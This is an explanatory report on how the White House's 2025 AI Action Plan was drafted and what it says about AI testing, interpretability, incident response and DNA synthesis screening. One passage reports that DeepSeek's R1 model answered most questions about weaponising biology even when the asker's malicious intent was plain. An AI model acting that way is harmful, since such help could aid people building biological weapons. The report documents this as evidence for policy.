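# How America's AI Action Plan Was Drafted, and What It Says About AI Safety

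## January to April 2025: the order for a plan and the public's comments

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* is the artificial intelligence (AI) strategy that the White House published on 23 July 2025. Its 28 pages contain more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, under three headings: innovation, infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and international diplomacy and security. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted at the time that the plan has no force of law and no direct authority over any agency, whereas the three executive orders that accompanied it do bind agencies. Most of the plan concerns growth and competition with China, but a smaller part covers safety, through research into how AI models work, tests of what they can do, and safeguards against their use in making biological weapons.

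### The order of 23 January

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) traces the plan to Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. Three days earlier, on the first day of his second term, Trump had signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and had given agencies a long list of tasks. Some accounts merge the revocation with the order of 23 January.

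The idea of an "action plan" dates from the presidential transition, according to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He spoke at CSIS, a Washington think tank, a week after the plan was published, and the transcript is titled *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He said Trump's team had debated whether to answer Biden's order with another AI strategy and decided it wanted "actions" that agencies could begin at once. He also called the six-month timetable tight by government standards.

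The order's stated aim is to preserve and extend the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and "human flourishing" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump gave three officials 180 days, until 22 July, to submit a plan for achieving it. They were the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the national security adviser. They had to coordinate with the president's economic and domestic policy assistants, the budget director, and the heads of any agencies that the science assistant and the national security adviser thought relevant. The word "safe" appears only once in the order, in the title of Biden's executive order on AI.

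Revoking Biden's order did not by itself undo what agencies had done under it. Trump told the same three officials to review those actions, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. So in early 2025 nobody outside the government knew which parts of the federal work on AI safety would survive, and many commenters on the plan urged the government to keep particular parts.

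### The offices and the officials

Kratsios directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small advisory office that he described at CSIS as a "wonky policy office that not a lot of people have heard of". The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates foreign and security policy, and is usually larger and stronger than OSTP. The national security adviser leads its staff. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with companies to test their models. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, so the comments from that spring use the old name.

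Much of the testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it gives useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model and why it produces a given output.

Kratsios held the science assistant post named in the order and also directed OSTP. In Trump's first term he was chief technology officer of the United States and acting undersecretary of defense for research and engineering. Between the two administrations he worked at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

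David Sacks was the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, called the "AI czar" in the press. He belonged to the president's own staff rather than OSTP, and the order put him alongside Kratsios, not under him. He had been chief operating officer of PayPal, founded the workplace network Yammer and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures.

In December 2024, Trump named Sriram Krishnan senior policy adviser for AI at OSTP. Krishnan formally belonged to the office that Kratsios came to lead, but his role was to work closely with Sacks. Sacks had recruited him, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile but detailed profile by a campaign group. Krishnan had worked at Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook, Snapchat and Twitter before becoming a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2021. He left the government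 in June 2026.

Dean Ball joined OSTP as senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology in April 2025, after the comment period had closed. He had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and wrote *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter on AI policy.

### The request for comments and who answered it

On 6 February 2025 OSTP issued a request for information (RFI), a formal notice asking the public for comments. It appeared as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), because NITRD, an office that coordinates federal computing research, handled the replies. OSTP asked for the "highest priority policy actions" and listed some twenty topics, from chips and data centres to procurement and export controls. Several relate to safety: the explainability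 and assurance of model outputs, cybersecurity, risks, technical and safety standards, and national security. Biosecurity was not on the list, although respondents could raise any AI policy topic.

Each respondent could send one submission of up to 15 pages by 15 March. It had to include a statement that the government could reuse its contents in the plan "without attribution", which makes it harder to trace the plan's sentences to their origin.

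The government published the comments on 24 April, according to NITRD (2025). The total was 10,068 after NITRD removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. An earlier figure, 8,755, still circulates. It comes from *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*, a report by the law firm Mintz that appeared soon after the deadline, before the government had released any comments. Neither Mintz nor NITRD explains the difference. Removing duplicates would have lowered the count, so the most likely reason is that the government had not finished logging the comments in March, but this is a guess.

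The fullest analysis of the comments is *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published five days after the release. Its staff used AI to extract recommendations from the submissions and sort them by topic. Individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions, about 93 per cent. Around 95 per cent of those individual submissions concerned AI and copyright, and many focused on the effects on artists. IFP judged more than 90 per cent of them to be extremely short, negative in tone and without substance, and about 40 per cent were anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym. IAPP's own analysis used 755 comments by organisations, which matches IFP's figures, and likewise found that nearly all the individuals had written about copyright.

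Some of these letters came from a campaign. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of comments on 40 federal AI notices, reproduces two nearly identical letters, one from an animation artist and the other from a small-business owner. Both criticize the "recent demand to create special carve outs in copyright law" by OpenAI and Google, which fits what the two companies had just asked for in their submissions on the plan. Across the 40 notices, 10,452 of 13,698 comments were under two pages, and individuals wrote at least 8,327 of those short comments. A short protest can show what people fear, but it contains little that a drafter can turn into an instruction to an agency.

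IFP therefore looked for policy proposals in 721 submissions from organisations, where it counted 4,784 recommendations. The most common subjects were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. IFP tagged 1,129 recommendations as infrastructure, 721 as security, 605 as evidence of AI's risks, 194 as export controls and 156 as open-source AI; a recommendation could have several tags. The 605 included calls for standard risk evaluations, outside audits, incident reporting, funding for interpretability research, and a well-funded group of government testers such as the AI Safety Institute. When organisations named a federal body that should act, they chose NIST or its AI Safety Institute about 8 per cent of the time and OSTP 5.5 per cent of the time.

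These figures measure how often organisations asked for something. IFP gives no error rate for the AI's sorting, so small gaps between topics mean little. But the figures do show that interpretability, evaluations and a federal testing body were already ordinary requests in the spring of 2025, before the plan included them.

### Testing and the AI Safety Institute

IFP noticed that frontier developers tended to avoid discussing evidence of risks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was an exception. The first recommendations in its submission, Anthropic (2025), concern the government's capacity to test powerful AI. The company asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the testing agreements the institute had signed with developers. It wanted NIST to write national-security evaluations with the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense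 and Homeland Security, and government testers to have classified computing facilities. If evidence showed critical national-security risks, it wanted the government to go beyond voluntary cooperation and require developers to test for them.

OpenAI's proposal looks similar but has different terms. In the company's submission, its vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as a single "front door" to the federal government. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Federal experts would develop standards for evaluating frontier models, test foreign models for back doors, and share classified intelligence about threats. Companies that took part would get easier routes to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and relief from state laws.

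Google's position was closer to OpenAI's. Just Security, a law and policy journal that compared the main submissions, reports that Google favoured joint work between the labs and the intelligence agencies to assess security threats, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. But Google opposed mandatory disclosures that might expose trade secrets or give attackers "a roadmap" around a model's safeguards.

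Among commenters outside the companies, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted the strictest rules. Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan* reports that the group called AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable" and asked for third-party national-security audits of advanced systems. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally wary of regulation, still wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute, arguing that without federal standards the states would write conflicting rules. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, thought the focus on national security was too narrow and asked NIST to assess whether AI systems work and whether they treat people fairly.

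New America, another think tank, disputed the premise of the exercise. It argued that Biden had built on the first Trump administration's work, and that much of his revoked order served the "human flourishing" that Trump's order names as a goal. Commenters agreed more about the testing body than the political quarrel over Biden's order would suggest. Anthropic and the Center for Data Innovation wanted to keep it, and OpenAI wanted to remake it.

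### Biosecurity and the security of the labs

Anthropic made the most specific case on biological weapons. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting aspects of their development, based on its own tests and backed up by exercises with the American and British government institutes. It had also tested R1, an openly released model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that R1 answered most questions about turning biology into a weapon even when the questioner's malicious intent was plain. Anthropic added that R1 did not itself have dangerous capabilities, but it worried about later models with the same lack of refusals.

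Much of this evidence was Anthropic's own, and some of it concerned a rival's product. Citing one's own material is normal in such comments. Tran and colleagues found that about half of businesses' submissions did so, and that this share was not reliably different from that of other groups. The claim about Claude is stronger than the claim about R1 because two government institutes participated.

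OpenAI mentioned biological threats only as part of "CBRN", one of the dangers on which it said the government should share intelligence. The American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reports that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, asked for closer oversight of biotechnology because of AI's growing role in genetic design. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked for nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA and RNA check the sequences ordered and the customers. Neither company asked for public money for interpretability research either. Both measures appear in the plan, so they must have come from somewhere other than these two submissions.

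Anthropic wanted NIST to write physical and cybersecurity standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI. It also wanted the intelligence agencies to open classified and unclassified channels to the labs, and the federal government to study what security highly agentic models, which act with little supervision, might one day need. Anthropic argued that a thief who copies a frontier model obtains the product of chips that export controls were meant to deny. It therefore asked for tighter controls, including on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for sale in China. OpenAI proposed keeping the existing tiers of countries but admitting more of them to the top tier, and Google complained of "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies.

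### State laws and copyright

OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the state legislatures that year and argued that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones. It wanted participating companies to be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, and cited as an example California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the exemption would take an act of Congress. Google also asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It wanted to limit liability as well, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes it as saying, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer pointed out that Google would then not be responsible if a user created a new pathogen with its model.

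Anthropic's submission does not mention state laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures defended them, arguing that the states had built up expertise where the federal government had little, and asked the administration to consult legislators of both parties.

Most of the comments were about copyright, which split the commenters along less predictable lines. The legal question is whether training a model on protected works counts as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI said it does, and argued on national security grounds that if Chinese developers have unrestricted data and American companies lack fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google asked for exceptions covering "copyrighted, publicly available material", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and Meta wanted Trump to declare training fair use by executive order. Anthropic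 did not mention copyright. On the other side, the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, called for licensing agreements, and a group of Hollywood actors, directors and writers told the administration that AI companies should negotiate licences like any other industry.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that campaigns against monopolies in technology, agreed with the companies about copyright law but with almost nothing else in their position. Its counsel Garcia (2025) argued that training makes something new out of the works it uses and that existing law already permits it. Garcia also argued that requiring developers to buy licences would drive out small firms and non-profit researchers and strengthen the large media owners, without solving artists' economic troubles. To counter concentrated power, Garcia proposed federally owned computing centres,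 open datasets, government-built models, and standards for explainability and transparency.

The thousands of artists and their opponents were arguing about copyright. As IAPP observed when the plan came out, it does not mention the subject.

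## April to July 2025: who wrote the plan and how agencies approved it

When Dean Ball started at OSTP in mid-April 2025, the plan was due in about three months. Most of what the public knows about the drafting comes from him, largely from interviews he gave in August and September 2025, just after he left the government. His accounts are consistent on the main points, but none of the interviews includes a draft or an agency's comments, so his estimates are hard to check.

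### The first draft

In the most detailed interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball says that OSTP received the lead role on the second or third day of the administration. Kratsios had sounded him out about a job before the inauguration, after Ball published an essay on what the new government should do about AI. Ball said in *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the hiring then took months. Congress sets OSTP's small budget, so many of its staff formally belong to other agencies, universities or non-profits. Ball said in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast on AI law, that the job included leading the drafting.

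He had a complete first draft by the end of April or early May, two or three weeks after he started. He estimates that it was between two-thirds and 75 per cent similar to the published plan. He could work this fast because he had done most of the research before he joined. Notes he made in February, in connection with the request for information, were already "pretty close". He advises anyone joining the White House to arrive with ideas worked out, because a staffer may have 20 minutes or an hour to settle a complicated question.

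Negotiating with the agencies took the next two and a half months, and Ball found it much harder than writing the draft. He compares the April text to a blurry image that the agencies' comments brought into focus. The 75 per cent figure can therefore be misleading, because changing a few words can turn an instruction to an agency into an invitation while barely altering the look of a 28-page document.

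### Holding the pen

OSTP controls no other agency's budget and has no formal power to make agencies act. When Ball left, it had perhaps 25 or 30 people, compared with the 150 or so he had heard worked there under Biden. But OSTP held the pen, Washington's term for keeping the master copy of a text and entering everyone else's edits. Agencies' edits often conflict, and the person with the master copy has to choose between them. Ball told Statecraft that this is "a mechanical reality". An agency that dislikes the result can refuse its approval or complain to someone more senior, but it then has to start a dispute over a few words.

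For most of the process that person was Ball. Many of the disputes were about credit. He told Frazier and colleagues that every agency wanted a mention in every bullet point, and he decided who got one. White House staff cannot use Google Docs because, as he understands it, a law on presidential records prevents it. So agencies sent him separate Word files, which he combined by hand.

His power had limits. He checked his methods with his superiors, three officials above him had to sign the plan, and he had to follow positions that the president's senior staff had agreed on.

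### Clearance, one objective at a time

Clearance is an agency's approval of the text that concerns it. For most policies, White House staff bring together every agency with a stake, discuss the idea and circulate drafts of the whole document. Ball had more freedom because the plan only makes recommendations, and he based his process on its layout. Each of the three pillars has roughly a dozen objectives, each with a heading, an explanatory paragraph and a few bulleted recommendations.

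Ball treated each objective almost as a separate document. He listed the agencies named in its bullets and added any others he thought had a stake. Each agency on the list received the paragraph and all the bullets under that objective, even if only one bullet mentioned it, so that it could see what the others would be doing. Agencies did not receive the objectives they weren't listed for. The Commerce Department, which appears throughout the plan, received nearly all of it.

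Ball and the agency then repeatedly discussed the wording, whether an action was technically sound, and sometimes whether to do it at all. They also scaled some actions to the agency's staff and money, because the plan had to rely on existing budgets and legal powers. Ball visited agencies in person to win over their leaders. By his count, this amounted to 20 or perhaps 40 interagency processes at once.

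White House offices got the complete text about a month before publication, roughly in late June, and could comment on all of it. The agencies saw the whole plan only at the last minute, and even then Ball asked them to clear only their own bullets.

He wanted to avoid comments from officials with no stake in a subject, which he thought would slow the plan down and kill some of its better ideas. He also feared leaks. He told The Cognitive Revolution that officials often leak a proposal to stop it, because a damaging news story alarms senior people who had not been following it.

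Ball also used AI to prepare for objections. He described a general idea to a large language model and had it respond as, for example, a veteran lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission speaking to a young White House adviser. He could then adjust the idea, or at least prepare an answer, before the real meeting. He also used models to learn which laws gave an agency the power to act. White House computers do not allow large language models, and he says he never showed one any text from the plan. He thinks using models saved time, which is plausible but rests on his impression.

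The objective on interpretability can serve as an example. It has three recommended actions:

- a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation
- a place for the subject in the government's next AI research strategy
- a "hackathon" in which academics test AI systems, run with several agencies including the Energy and Homeland Security departments

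Under Ball's rules, all three bullets would have gone to the Defense Department, the Commerce Department (which contains CAISI), the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security, although the last two are involved only in the hackathon. The Treasury would have received nothing unless Ball thought it had a stake. Before sending the text, he could have asked an AI model how a career official at the National Science Foundation might object. If two agencies had wanted to lead the research, he would have chosen between them. White House offices would have read the objective in June as part of the whole plan, and the agencies would have given their final approval in July. Ball has not described the actual negotiation over this objective, so what each agency asked for is unknown.

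The method relied on Ball knowing which agencies had a stake in which passages. He rates his own knowledge of the federal government as "intermediate fluency", and an agency he overlooked would have seen a passage affecting it only shortly before publication. He maintains that the plan surprised no agency's leaders. He also told Statecraft that he "only barely" got to work with the intelligence agencies, although the plan gives them difficult jobs such as monitoring Chinese AI labs. Someone else may have negotiated those passages, but he does not say who.

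### The executive orders and the National Security Council

Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, on data centre permits, exports of American AI, and political bias in the AI models the government buys. Ball thought the orders needed the ordinary process, despite its delays, because they bind agencies. He says they still moved faster than Biden's orders and were shorter.

Rumours of the order on bias leaked, a problem Ball wanted to avoid with the plan. By his account, most people expected something far broader than the order Trump signed. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested to him that the order read as if two people had written it for two audiences, because a sharp preamble about "woke" ideas is followed by cautious procurement rules. Ball partly agreed, but said the discussions behind it had been nuanced throughout.

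In late May, while agencies were working on their parts of the plan, Marco Rubio reorganised the NSC. Rubio was secretary of state and had also become national security adviser at the start of the month. Much of the technology policy that the NSC had shared with OSTP passed to OSTP by default, and anything related to AI went to Ball. He might, for example, inherit a half-finished executive order and have to settle its contents with every agency that would carry it out.

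OSTP gained standing inside the White House, but Ball thinks it may have lost some with agencies. Even a cabinet secretary finds it hard to resist when all the president's senior advisers agree, and much of that pressure had come from the NSC. The reorganisation came about a month after the first draft, so it cannot explain what Ball put into the plan, but it may have affected how hard he could push when an agency wanted something removed.

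### Who did what

Ball, who was still a White House adviser when he announced the plan on 23 July, named Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio as its authors. They held the three posts that Trump had made responsible for the plan in January. Officials of that rank seldom write such documents themselves, and accounts differ on who wrote this one.

Sources credit different people with the plan. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, says Sacks and Krishnan "produced the report". The host's notes to *Inside White House AI Policy*, a July 2026 interview with Krishnan on the podcast Law, disrupted, say he "largely developed" it. But the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, from June 2026, call Ball the "primary staff drafter", and the Revolving Door Project's profile of Ball calls him the "primary author".

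The evidence for Ball is stronger. He has described the work in detail several times, and Krishnan's interview with Law, disrupted does not contradict him. Krishnan said that Trump gave "us" four to five months to come up with the plan, that he was very proud of it, and that he and Sacks were "a big part" of the administration's work on AI. He talked about what the plan was for, as he had at conferences in 2025 and 2026, but did not claim to have written the text. The Revolving Door Project, which is hostile to both men, says only that Krishnan was "involved in drafting". It may have relied on Ball's interviews, so its agreement with him adds only a little. Fortune's wording could mean that Sacks and Krishnan oversaw the work.

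Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he was "not the single author" and that many people contributed but only a few led the drafting.

Kratsios ran the office responsible for the plan and recruited Ball, and at least one of the plan's main ideas was his. He told CSIS that the programme to export American AI grew out of his first-term efforts to persuade other governments to replace equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Those efforts struggled because the United States could not put together attractive packages of its own, so this time he wanted to offer chips, models and applications together, with government financing.

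Sacks supplied much of the political outlook, which Krishnan summed up with Sacks's phrase that the government should "let Silicon Valley cook". Krishnan had some part in the drafting, but none of these accounts links him to a particular passage. Rubio's part in the text is the least clear, since Ball had finished or nearly finished his first draft when Rubio took over as national security adviser.

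### What the comments changed

The dates suggest that the public comments played a smaller role in the plan than officials implied. Ball thanked the public on release day and called the comments "essential", and Kratsios told CSIS that OSTP "ingested" all 10,000 or so. The government published the comments on 24 April, when Ball's first draft was nearly complete. OSTP had held them since March, so he could read them before the public did, but by then he had done most of his research.

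He says he read a great many comments and found a few extremely useful. Some made specific proposals about power for data centres, a subject he was still learning. Others raised matters he would never have considered, such as the views of dairy farmers. He told Frazier and colleagues that he and his own colleagues turned down many good ideas from the comments to keep the plan short.

Besides receiving comments, he met hundreds of people from outside government, and perhaps more than a thousand, by his own estimate. But the Paperwork Reduction Act makes it slow for officials to ask more than nine people or companies the same question, so he could not easily survey the AI developers, for instance.

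The comments therefore probably improved details without setting the agenda. Two of the plan's safety measures, on nucleic acid synthesis screening and interpretability, were not requested in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's submission. Other organisations did ask for interpretability funding, but both measures most likely came from existing policy and Ball's own earlier interests. Before he joined the government, Ball had publicly praised the Biden administration's 2024 framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening, and he then helped to rewrite it. He also acknowledges that interpretability mattered to Biden's officials.

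### What stayed out or stayed vague

The dairy farmers' comments did not lead to a section on agriculture. Ball wanted one, but he had too few proposals he was sure of and no time to develop more. He also ran out of time for case studies of particular sectors, such as record-keeping in hospitals and the health system for military veterans, which he told The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026 he had been "really passionate" about. This seems inconsistent with what he told Frazier and colleagues in August 2025, that nothing he deeply cared about and pushed for had failed to get in. Perhaps he had not pushed for the case studies, but he expressed more regret in 2026.

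On the power grid, the plan sets broad goals because the detailed proposals were not ready. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted the federal energy regulator to have utilities offer faster connections to data centres that agree to cut their demand at times. Utilities build grids for the hottest days, so the grids have spare capacity for most of the year. He cited a Duke University estimate that existing grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their demand for just 0.25 per cent of the year. But when a data centre applies for a connection, the utility models it as always drawing full power, and may conclude that it needs a new power plant. However, the regulator has authority only where interstate transmission lines are involved, and the states control much of the rest.

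The plan also contains little on AI governance, meaning rules for AI developers. Ball has given two reasons. He thought such rules should mostly come from Congress, while the plan covered only what the executive branch could do alone. He also found the range of acceptable opinion inside the administration narrow, so he may have left out some ideas because he expected his colleagues to reject them. He wrote partly for how the same officials would read the plan in a few years, hoping they would see more in it once they took advanced AI more seriously.

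He now thinks the plan reads more like three dozen separate objectives than one strategy, and that two more months would have helped. The clearance method probably contributed to this lack of unity, because most agencies spent the summer improving their own parts without seeing the others.

### Did industry shape the plan?

Critics point first to the people involved. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former firm, each gave $2.5 million to a group supporting Trump's 2024 campaign, according to the Revolving Door Project. Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home. Ball and Kratsios had earlier ties to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that the Revolving Door Project links to the technology billionaires Peter Thiel and Elon Musk.

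The launch strengthened the impression. Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, co-hosted it with the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of legislators and technology investors. Speakers included the heads of the chip companies Nvidia and AMD, and AMD's Lisa Su called the plan "an excellent blueprint". Goldman thought the event showed how keen Silicon Valley's leaders were to be on good terms with the administration.

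Kratsios stresses how many kinds of people took part, from Hollywood stars to banks and civil society groups. This is a weak answer because it shows only who wrote to OSTP. Krishnan defends the closeness to industry as a strategy. He argues that America will stay ahead of China by letting its companies innovate, and that the plan still takes account of the risks.

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that information companies gave him in private was often "a very important part of my decision making". But he found their briefings guarded, noticed that policy staff grew nervous when researchers went into technical detail, and suspected he had known more about the labs before he joined the government. He also does not accept everything the companies want. He told Frazier and colleagues that it would be "complete insanity" to shield a developer from state laws and liability merely because it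 had published some documents about its model.

This evidence establishes access and a shared outlook, but it does not show that a company dictated any passage. The plan includes safety measures that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had requested and omits the support on copyright that OpenAI, Google and Meta had wanted, which also counts against the claim that companies simply dictated it. Trump did take the companies' side on copyright in his speech at the launch, where he also called for a single federal standard to override state AI laws.

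## July 2025: what the plan says about AI safety, testing and biosecurity

The plan's safety measures are spread across its three pillars (innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security), all under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions".

The plan's bullets are all recommendations, even those that begin with "require" or "mandate". Ball pointed out to Statecraft that the text never uses "shall", the word that makes an executive order binding on officials.

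### The words "safety" and "alignment"

The word "safety" occurs once in the White House text, as part of "safety-critical" in a passage on cybersecurity. "Alignment" occurs three times. The plan uses it for job-training money that matches employers' needs, for allies that copy American export controls, and for Chinese models that repeat Communist Party talking points. It never uses the word as AI researchers do, for the problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend.

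America's AI Action Plan discusses many AI safety topics under the terms "security", "reliability" and "risk". In the introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio list three principles that apply to the whole plan. One is that the government must prevent advanced technology from being misused or stolen, and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

Kratsios gave CSIS a reason for avoiding the word "safety". When the Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute, he said, "no one could really define what safety was", and some people meant diversity while others meant weapons. He did not offer a definition of his own, but the comments on the plan give his point some support. Anthropic wanted the institute to test for weapons risks, while CDT wanted NIST to check whether AI systems treat people fairly.

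### Interpretability and robustness

America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that engineers often "cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". This makes a model's behaviour hard to predict, so advanced AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan therefore argues for interpretability research as a way to make AI more useful to the military, and does not argue that AI might itself become dangerous.

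Besides interpretability, the research programme led by DARPA would cover AI control and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly when given inputs designed to make it fail. In the hackathon, academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness and security vulnerabilities. The plan sets no budget or deadline for either.

Ball gave The Cognitive Revolution an example of the problem. When he asked o3, an OpenAI model, about AI policy, it inferred that he had worked on the subject at the White House. He wondered how this affected its answers, and thought nobody understood that very well. An officer who relies on a model to summarise intelligence would have the same worry. Ball expected DARPA to invest heavily in research on such questions.

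The military argument has a political advantage because an official can accept it without believing that AI might escape human control. The same research could also help people who do believe that. But the argument gives DARPA little reason to fund research with no defence use.

### Evaluations for agencies and regulators

A separate objective, "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", is mostly about whether AI works reliably in ordinary use. NIST, including CAISI, would publish guidelines to help federal agencies test AI systems for their own purposes and check that the systems comply with existing law. CAISI would hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would pay for testbeds, which are secure but realistic settings where researchers can try AI systems in areas such as farming, transport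 or health care. NIST and the science agencies would also support research on how to measure AI systems, and the Commerce Department would convene a NIST consortium to develop new methods.

Kratsios thinks measurement is CAISI's proper job, because CAISI is part of a standards agency. He told CSIS that the state of the art in testing for biological risk was "literally having a biologist ask questions to the model". Nobody knew how to turn that into a standard that many countries could use. He argued that better methods would also help businesses, such as a bank that wants to be sure a model will not leak its customers' data.

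METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had asked for something more demanding in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025). It wanted the government to lead the writing of formal standards for how and when developers should measure dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. The plan's guidelines are for agencies, and the plan does not specify when developers should test.

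One sentence in America's AI Action Plan could still lead to binding rules. It says that regulators should, over time, "explore the use of evaluations in their application of existing law". Kratsios wants each sector's regulator to oversee AI in its own field, with the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, regulating AI that diagnoses disease. Such a regulator might one day require particular tests. But general-purpose models don't belong to any single sector, so this approach would probably miss the risks that worried METR.

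### Testing frontier models for weapons and cyber risks

America's AI Action Plan covers those risks under its third pillar. It says the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also argues that because America leads in AI, the dangers in its own models are a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. Testing American models would thus give the government early warning about foreign ones.

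CAISI would lead the tests "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that have expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. It would also check foreign AI systems used in the American economy for back doors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) and other malicious behaviour. CAISI and the national security agencies would keep the tests up to date, and agencies would prioritise hiring leading AI researchers.

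Kratsios told CSIS that one practical reason to involve the government is that it already employs specialists, for example at the Energy Department's national laboratories, who know the dangers and can try to get dangerous answers out of a model. He said they could also help build the testing tools.

These passages gave CAISI a continuing role, at least on paper. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who interviewed Kratsios, said he had heard some people in Washington call it the most important agency in the world and others say it should be abolished immediately. He thought the plan was the administration's clearest statement so far on CAISI's future. Like OpenAI's proposal, the plan includes voluntary cooperation and tests of foreign models, but it lacks the exemption from state laws that OpenAI wanted for participating companies.

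### AI incident response

The plan's second pillar includes an objective on what to do when AI systems fail. The drafters' reason is that a failure could disrupt critical services or infrastructure, so the government should prepare in advance. They would add AI to the procedures that already exist for cyberattacks:

- NIST, including CAISI, would work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and equipment for response teams, such as "fly-away kits" that a team can take to the site of an incident.
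- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would revise its response playbooks, so that an agency's head of information security has to consult its chief AI officer, CAISI and others.
- The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would encourage people to share information about weaknesses in AI systems.

A related objective calls for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which operators of critical infrastructure could share information on threats to AI security. But the plan would only "encourage" sharing, and it does not propose requiring developers to report incidents. It also concentrates on breakdowns and attacks. *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes guidance for AI developers, credits the passage on incident response but finds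 that the plan does less about other problems, such as models that state falsehoods or lead users to treat them as human.

### How synthesis screening works

The biosecurity objective begins with AI's promise for medicine, then warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". An AI model can supply only information, but someone who wants to build a virus also needs genetic material. Laboratories commonly order this material from specialised companies, and screening takes place at the point of sale.

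A company that receives an order compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the closest match is dangerous, the order contains a "sequence of concern", and the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. A September 2024 revision to OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) allows companies to skip the customer check when a sequence meets this definition but poses no known risk.

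Screening was voluntary until the Biden administration. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the health department published guidelines in 2010 and updated them in 2023, but could not enforce them. Most companies, but not all, had promised through an industry consortium to screen. Biden's 2023 order on AI tied screening to research grants. Under the framework that followed in April 2024, scientists with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines that make them, only from companies that complied, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

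The system's weakness was that it depended largely on each company's word. A company declared that it followed the framework and had to renew the declaration every year, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The centre advises buyers to look for the declaration on the company's website or ask for a copy.

The White House plan would replace "voluntary attestation" with enforcement. All institutions that receive federal money for scientific research, not just for the life sciences, would have to use suppliers with "robust" screening of sequences and customers. The plan does not define "robust" or specify how enforcement would work.

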